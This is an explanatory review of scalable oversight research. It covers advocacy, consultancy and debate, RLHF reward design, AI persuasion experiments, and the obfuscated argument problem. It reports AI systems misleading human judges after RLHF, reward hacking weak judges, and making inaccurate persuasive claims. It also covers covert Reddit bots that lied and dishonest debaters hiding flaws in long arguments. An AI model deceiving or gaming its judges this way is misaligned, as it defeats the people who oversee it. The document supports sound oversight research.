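# Oversight of AI systems that argue, as advocates or as judges

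## Advocacy, appraisal and the problem of judging arguments one cannot check

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided. AI systems now write programs, proofs and research reports that many of their users could not have written, and they can argue at any length that the work is right. Researchers use the term "judge" for whoever reads these arguments and decides whether to accept the work. The judge may be a person or another AI model, often a weaker one.

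Suppose a company wants to know whether a drug taken in pregnancy affects the offspring. Its researchers give the drug to 10 pregnant rats and a placebo to 10 others, and later weigh all 160 pups. The pups whose mothers received the drug are lighter. An AI system writes a 200-page report on the study, and in its statistical analysis it treats the 160 weights as independent. The official who must decide whether that assumption is justified has no training in statistics and will not gain it by rereading the report.

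The answer is no, because the researchers assigned the drug to mothers, and the pups in a litter share a mother and her dose. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments*, a 2023 guide, defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can treat independently of the others. Here that entity is a mother with her litter, so the sample size is 20. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give a starker example of the same mistake. A researcher who weighs the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each has ten measurements, but can't draw any conclusions from them about male and female mice in general.

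Professionals often get this wrong. Lazic and his co-authors drew a random sample of 200 papers in which researchers had treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22% had counted correctly, 46% had not, and 32% gave too little detail for even a specialist to tell. *Effects of postnatal corticosteroids on lung development in newborn animals*, a systematic review, found a similar error in 41 of 51 studies. So the official cannot rely on common practice.

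*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets out the two standard definitions of scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The first definition fits a statistician who lacks the time to check the study, while the second fits the official, who could spend a month on it and still be unable to judge it. Research on AI argument mostly concerns people in her position. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods from this research in production.

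### What the judge gets to read

In direct answering, the judge decides without AI help. The official sees 160 pups, thinks that sounds like a lot, and guesses. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses direct answering as a baseline, because help from a stronger model should at least be better than none.

Advocacy means arguing for a side that somebody has assigned, or that training rewards, whether or not it is true. An AI system assigned to defend the assumption that each pup counts as a separate data point might write that a technician weighed every pup separately, that pups differ in weight even within a litter, and that many published papers count pups this way. All of this could be true, but the system never mentions who received the drug, which is the fact that decides the question. A rule against false statements would not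 catch this omission. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the general point that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it.

An arrangement in which one AI system argues for one answer to a judge goes by the name of consultancy. The judge can usually put questions to the consultant. In most experiments the experimenters assign the answer and make it the wrong one half the time, so the consultant's choice of side carries no information at all. In open consultancy the AI system chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy, which would cover a good deal of ordinary chatbot use. (It is closer to the open kind, as nobody has told the chatbot which answer to defend.)

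In a consultancy, the official would have to ask "who got the drug?", and if she knew to ask that, she would hardly need the consultant. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran consultancies with human experts and examined the ones where the judge got the answer wrong. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

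Appraisal has different incentives. An appraiser assesses an answer or argument with no assigned side and is free to agree or disagree. It might write of the rat study that the pups are not independent, the sample size is 20, and the researchers should redo the analysis on litter averages. If they had used litter averages from the start, the same appraiser could have approved the analysis, and its approval would have been some evidence that the analysis was sound. Many experiments use a critic, an AI system that comments on another system's answer. The experimenters may tell the critic to attack the answer or leave it free to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe their critic, which could agree, as "closer to a verifier than an advocate".

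The official still has to take the appraisal more or less on trust, because she cannot tell a competent appraiser from a confident one that has misread the methods chapter. If the appraiser's developers trained it on rewards for pleasing judges, it is also biased toward what judges like, even though nobody assigned it a side.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions, much as lawyers do in court, and a judge decides which is right. Three researchers proposed this method for AI in 2018. The official, acting as judge, reads the same defence of the assumption alongside an opponent's reply that the experimenters gave either the drug or the placebo to 20 mothers, as page 43 states, and nothing to the pups. If the defender denies this, the official can check page 43. If it admits the fact but argues that it doesn't matter, she has to decide whether pups from one litter are likely to resemble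 each other, which she can think about without a statistics course. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will reduce a question too large for the judge to a few that she can handle.

That requires an opponent who finds the flaw and a judge who sees its importance, and either can fail. Among the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues found that in 46% the honest debater had left important evidence unused. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater did make. (One debate could count under both.)

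### From verdict to reward

Developers also feed thousands of verdicts back into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

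*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of such a pair of answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the human rater preferred the second answer. In the usual formula, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects the scores only if the rater happens to know the right answer.

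In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. Bias is the more worrying fault in training, because a model can learn to trigger mistakes that the judge makes consistently but cannot exploit random ones.

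Reward hacking occurs when a model in training raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. When those errors are a judge's systematic errors, it can be called judge hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced judge hacking on mathematics problems by training a model against a fixed, weaker AI judge with no opponent. The model's reward rose while its answers became less accurate.

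Michael and colleagues argue that if human raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs, with rewards built to resemble human evaluation. The reward for programs used only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 readers with three minutes per question, and 10 students with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after training.

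After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. On items that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. With a more general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped making the contradictions that had exposed the untrained model's errors. Nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the judges hurried, and the percentages would surely change with different models or judges. But one would expect a change in the same direction wherever a model can find a way to earn reward for false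 answers.

### True, supported, convincing

A judge can assess whether a conclusion is true, whether the argument supports it, and (by noticing her own reaction) whether the argument persuades. These questions are easy to confuse, but four arguments about the rat study show how they differ.

- "The assumption is wrong, because the technician knew which pups had had the drug." The conclusion is true. The reason is beside the point, since the technician's knowledge might bias the weighing but has no bearing on whether littermates count separately. A lay reader who has heard of blind trials may well find it convincing.
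- "The assumption is wrong, because the researchers gave either the drug or the placebo to 20 mothers, and nothing to the pups themselves." True and well supported, and it may still lose before a judge who feels that 160 measurements must beat 20.
- "The assumption is fine, because the technician weighed each pup separately." False, unsupported, and persuasive enough that working scientists act on it.
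- "The assumption is fine, because page 43 states that the researchers dosed each newborn pup separately, by lot." Suppose page 43 does state this, through a copying error. The argument then gives decent support to a false conclusion.

Most experiments on AI argument score only whether the judge reached the true answer. The judge that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used rules on the final answer and ignores the quality of the reasoning, so under their scoring the argument about the technician's knowledge would deserve to win. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, treat this as the designer's choice. If the reward ought to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as an error by the checker. The choice matters in the rat case because an official who accepted the argument about the technician would order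 the company to weigh the pups again, blind, and the company would submit another 160 weights.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and a judge rules on each.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct answers | 55 | 5 |
| 40 wrong answers | 25 | 15 |

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Here the judge accepts 55 correct answers and rejects 15 wrong ones out of 100, so its accuracy is 70%. The 25 wrong answers that it accepts are false positives, a rate of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The 5 correct answers that it rejects are false negatives, a rate of 5 out of 60, or about 8%. Of the 80 answers that the judge accepts, 55 are correct, so its approval raises the chance that an answer is right only from 60% to 69%.

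Accuracy alone would hide most of this. A judge who accepts 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones scores 70%, the same as the judge in the table, but has a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 33%. A judge who accepts everything still scores 60%. Because accuracy overrates a judge who leans towards one verdict, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. This is the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers, each of which is lowered by both misses and false alarms. The judge in the table gets 0.64, the stricter one 0.70, and the one who accepts everything 0.38.

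The two 70% judges would also differ in training. The first rewards 92% of correct answers and 62.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 29 points, while the stricter judge's gap is 42 points. Gupta and Joshi show that if errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the strength of the training signal is proportional to this gap, so the model learns nothing when the gap is zero.

This condition seldom holds for a judge of arguments, whose errors depend on how an answer reads. According to the survey, random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

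It is less clear which of the two errors is worse. Elasky and colleagues hold that a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward. A code-generation experiment in the survey is consistent with this view. With the gap fixed at 30 points, the model scored slightly lower when false positives dominated (14.6) than when false negatives did (16.0), compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also reports on models trained with faulty rewards, cautions that its results do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

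Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a judge is. An official who is 55% confident in a wrong answer will probably consult a statistician, while one who is 95% confident will not. Calibration is the match between confidence and results, so a calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured it by sorting verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averaging the gaps between stated confidence and actual success. For final verdicts, the average gap was 0.11 in debates between humans and 0.17 in human consultancies.

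They also gave judges an incentive to report their confidence honestly. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she had put on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round she asked for. Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge loses 0.15 points for putting 90% on the right answer, 3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one, and 1 for answering 50%. Even so, judges who reported more than 90% confidence were right less often than they believed, whether they heard from one expert or two, and whether the experts were people or AI systems.

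## AI persuaders tested against expert humans

An advocate is easiest to study with no opponent and a listener who doesn't have to give a verdict. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models this way against people who persuade competitively or professionally. The researchers came from Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

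In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

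The researchers selected 87 talented amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and included four world champions. To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the proposals, gave them three weeks' notice and paid them for about eight hours of research. The amateurs and debaters competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received £140 an hour.

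| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, relative to control | AI models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 championship debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The researchers also estimated an effect for each individual human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was more persuasive than the models.

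In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that donations of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real ones. That seems right, because a person deciding what to do with a £1 bonus has little reason to resist, and canvassers who have to type lose whatever advantage they have in person.

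### Quantity and speed

To find out whether people could catch up with the AI, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

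The researchers also tested the AI at roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between people and models. The models' advantage is therefore unlikely to have come from charm or a special insight into people.

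The slower AI differed in length, delay and number of claims all at once, so this evidence can't separate their effects. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), partly fills this gap. It randomly assigned persuasion strategies to 19 models in experiments with 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people had feared would be the models' great advantage, added less than half a point.

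Nobody has established why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include something that appeals to a particular listener. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. This last possibility is the most worrying for oversight, since a model can produce a long list for almost any conclusion.

### Are the claims true?

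Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also had an AI model with web access check 466,769 of the persuaders' claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

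The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs short of true ones. Telling it to be truthful may not be enough to prevent false claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments during election campaigns, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that models told to be truthful still made substantially more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

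Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared true and false advocacy more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. With the safeguards, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment.

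The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. Its case against the conspiracy worked about as well as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model stopped defending the theory, which explains part of the fall. But accurate claims can also support a false conclusion. Without the instruction, the conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy by about 11 points.

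Newer models differ widely in how often they make false claims. When asked to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 4 82% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. GPT-5.2 did so 4% of the time, mainly because it usually refused the assignment or argued the opposite side. The accuracy of a persuasive model therefore depends heavily on its developer and its instructions.

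Listeners provide little protection against inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments with expert humans, listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI models are not winning elections, even if they can beat champion debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet in key races Democrats did about four points better than in the polls. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored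 above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

Some of this evidence is weak. Part of it concerns advertisements rather than conversations, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli's most informative example is a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand people texted, but they stayed far longer than most participants in the experiments.

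In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end, some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. Those effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote in a hypothetical referendum.

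The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The covert chatbot's remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. This fits the explanation based on quantity of information, since a passing mention can contain very few claims.

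Sceptics of AI's influence are right so far, but a model can be very persuasive once people are listening. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. Linch describes a case where attention was easy to get. Researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds, and the accounts appear to have outperformed about 98% of the human users. The accounts also lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim.

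The models' effect on opinion also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, nor was either group's effect on donations.

### What a listener's conviction is worth

These obstacles should give an overseer little reassurance. The official with the 200-page rat study has to read it for her job, and she may approve the drug the same afternoon. In that respect she is more like a participant in the experiments than a voter who ignores a text message.

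A judge who knows that a report's author has an interest in the outcome ought to be more careful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such knowledge matters with 1,500 British adults who talked to the same persuasive chatbot. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 with a label saying it was AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue, support rose by 6.3 points. Knowing that they were listening to an advocate therefore halved the effect. But the researchers didn't test whether people discounted bad arguments more than good ones, and discounting both equally would not help a judge tell them apart.

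The conspiracy experiments give a rough estimate of how strongly a listener's conviction counts as evidence of the truth. An average shift toward the model's side is almost no evidence that the side was true, because the shifts were about the same size in both directions. Very large shifts are slightly better evidence. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of listeners moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the conspiracy, and 7% did when it argued for it. If both assignments are equally common, a listener who moved that far had heard the case against the conspiracy about 70% of the time. Even that figure may be too high, since belief started at about 55 on the 100-point scale and had more room to fall than to rise. The official's certainty after reading the report would therefore be a poor reason to approve the analysis.

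## The 2018 proposal for AI debate and its first serious problem

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving a persuasive model an equally capable opponent and rewarding each for beating the other. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions where a person can't recognise a good answer even after hearing it explained. A critic could point out flaws in the answer, but the person might not be able to tell whether the flaws were real, and a critic of the critic would have the same problem. In a debate, the models keep responding to each other until one makes a point that the person can judge.

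Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither can benefit from helping the other deceive the judge.

The verdict is the reward in training. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which debates itself on many questions and gets better at whatever wins. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a reward model can judge in their place, as in RLHF. After training, users can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

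The proposal doesn't assign sides, whereas in most later experiments researchers have given one debater the wrong answer to see whether it can win. Irving and colleagues hoped that two fully trained debaters would both tell the truth. That hope rests on their assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every statement consistent with the others and with the facts, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They treat the assumption as an empirical matter, and it could easily hold for some subjects and fail for others.

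The proposal's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after each statement, and the debate ends when one side has nothing to say that would change it again. The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and each has an incentive to choose the strongest objection available.

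### From a disputed total to one number

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly, given the right evidence. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It contains P and NP, and most specialists believe it is much larger than either.

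If a fast program $H$ that accepts or rejects replaces the human judge, $H$ alone can settle questions $q$ in P. If one adviser may supply evidence $x$, the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H$ accept, or $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$, and the judge can then settle questions in NP. If an opponent may reply with $y$, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$, so Alice needs a statement that $H$ accepts whatever the reply. Each further round adds another pair of moves. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect play before a suitable judge settles any problem in PSPACE.

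They illustrate this with counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the count for 9 to 16. Alice divides it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the count for 13 to 16. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the claim about 15–16, so Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Alice loses.

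Alice could have put the extra prime in a different range, but her counts have to add up to seven, so one of them is always wrong. If she had said six, she could have given true counts every time, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million numbers down to one, which is the only number the judge tests.

The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the example, Bob wins because he can count the primes in each half himself, so he always knows which half to challenge.

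### Six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels, three each. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the six pixels.

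The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, suggests that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked from random pixels but between only two in the debate. The researchers partly corrected for this by letting the liar try all nine false digits and counting the image as a loss if any of them succeeded. They also ran a version in which the liar named no digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one out of ten. Accuracy in that version was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate still helped, but the gain with six pixels fell from 29.5 points to 15, so making a debater commit to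 a claim in advance seems to matter a good deal.

Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment could not show whether training makes debaters honest, because the researchers decided in advance who would lie and the players did not learn. A search program chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge itself. The players also knew more than the judge but did not reason any better. Unlike a sentence, a revealed pixel can't be false or ambiguous, though it can still mislead. Irving and colleagues also tried debates in words, with people arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but these games were informal.

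### Physics debates between people

Researchers at OpenAI ran a harder test with people in late 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on tricky physics questions before judges who knew little physics. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

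Early debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They also exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air when answering one objection and only the ice when answering another.

The researchers changed the rules to deal with this. Debaters had to divide each argument into a few short claims, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, which would not know which meaning had since become convenient. (This is easy with an AI system, but the human debaters had to approximate it.)

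Barnes ran into a remaining difficulty while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it.

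In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is so large that neither can find the wrong steps, which are very few and perhaps only one.

They illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. In a slightly adapted version of their example, both debaters know that the number isn't prime, because a quick test shows this without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root. So the debater splits the numbers in that interval into 1,024 ranges, chosen so that each is equally likely to contain a factor, and claims separately that each one contains no factor. Exactly 1,023 of these claims are true.

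The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but neither debater can do the computation needed to find it. Unlike Bob, who always knew which half of the primes to challenge, this debater has to guess. After ten guesses, the one remaining range has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. Even if the judge could check that range completely, she would almost certainly find the claim about it true, and the false conclusion would win.

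The honest debater can present its own argument, made up of the quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. The opponent then replies that the proof must contain a mistake but that it can't say where. The honest debater made the same objection about the 1,024 ranges, where it was true. Here the objection is false, but it sounds the same to the judge.

Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps a judge decide whether it is sound. Suppose she reads an argument with 1,024 steps and thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that exactly one is wrong. She checks ten at random and finds no mistake. This result is certain if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it is flawed, so her confidence that it is sound should rise only from 50% to 50.2%. Even after she checks 512 steps without finding a mistake, it should be only 67%. If she ignores doubts that aren't about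 a particular step, she will accept false arguments, but if she gives in to them, no long argument can win, even a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano concede that the example with the large number probably wouldn't fool anyone, because a judge could see that a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. The physics questions worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the ones they were studying, and these looked much like honest arguments. The honest arguments were long too. In two examples, the researchers had about 30 claims after writing out less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement the judge would have to settle over any one claim was whether it was nearly certain or 96% likely.

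Barnes and Christiano also describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose mistake is hard to find. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the claim is true and that the claim implies the answer, and defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the mistake could be anywhere in the argument, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know where. An expert opponent may sense that something is wrong, but her intuition may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and she can't turn it into steps for a judge to check.

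In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written several of these arguments and concluded from reading them that a practised debater could produce more, but nobody measured how often the arguments beat an honest opponent.

The theoretical problem doesn't depend on those trials, because the PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems where a fast checker that uses random numbers, and may occasionally err, can verify a written proof. In practice, a debater would have to be able to write out the whole argument. The debaters could then hand over their complete arguments for checking, and debate would lose much of its original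 appeal.

### Leaving the debate undecided

Later protocols try to defeat obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of debate. An earlier, simpler response was to let the judge decline to choose. Irving and colleagues had already suggested rewarding debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, while warning that debate would be useless if admitting ignorance worked on every question. A research plan described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* allows a debate to end undecided if neither side presents a complete, convincing argument. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same plan, Bowman (2023) said that a judge should be able to stay at 50% even when one debater has argued much better but hasn't fully made the case. The judge in the example could then decline to believe 1,024 claims she hadn't checked.

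The judge would also have to reject a sound argument of the same length. Bowman accepts that the method fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The PSPACE analogy was attractive because of such questions, since the judge was supposed to need only one path through an argument too large to read. Under the Anthropic plan, the judge evaluates the whole argument. According to the update, some questions could therefore take enormous resources to resolve, and others could be impossible to resolve.

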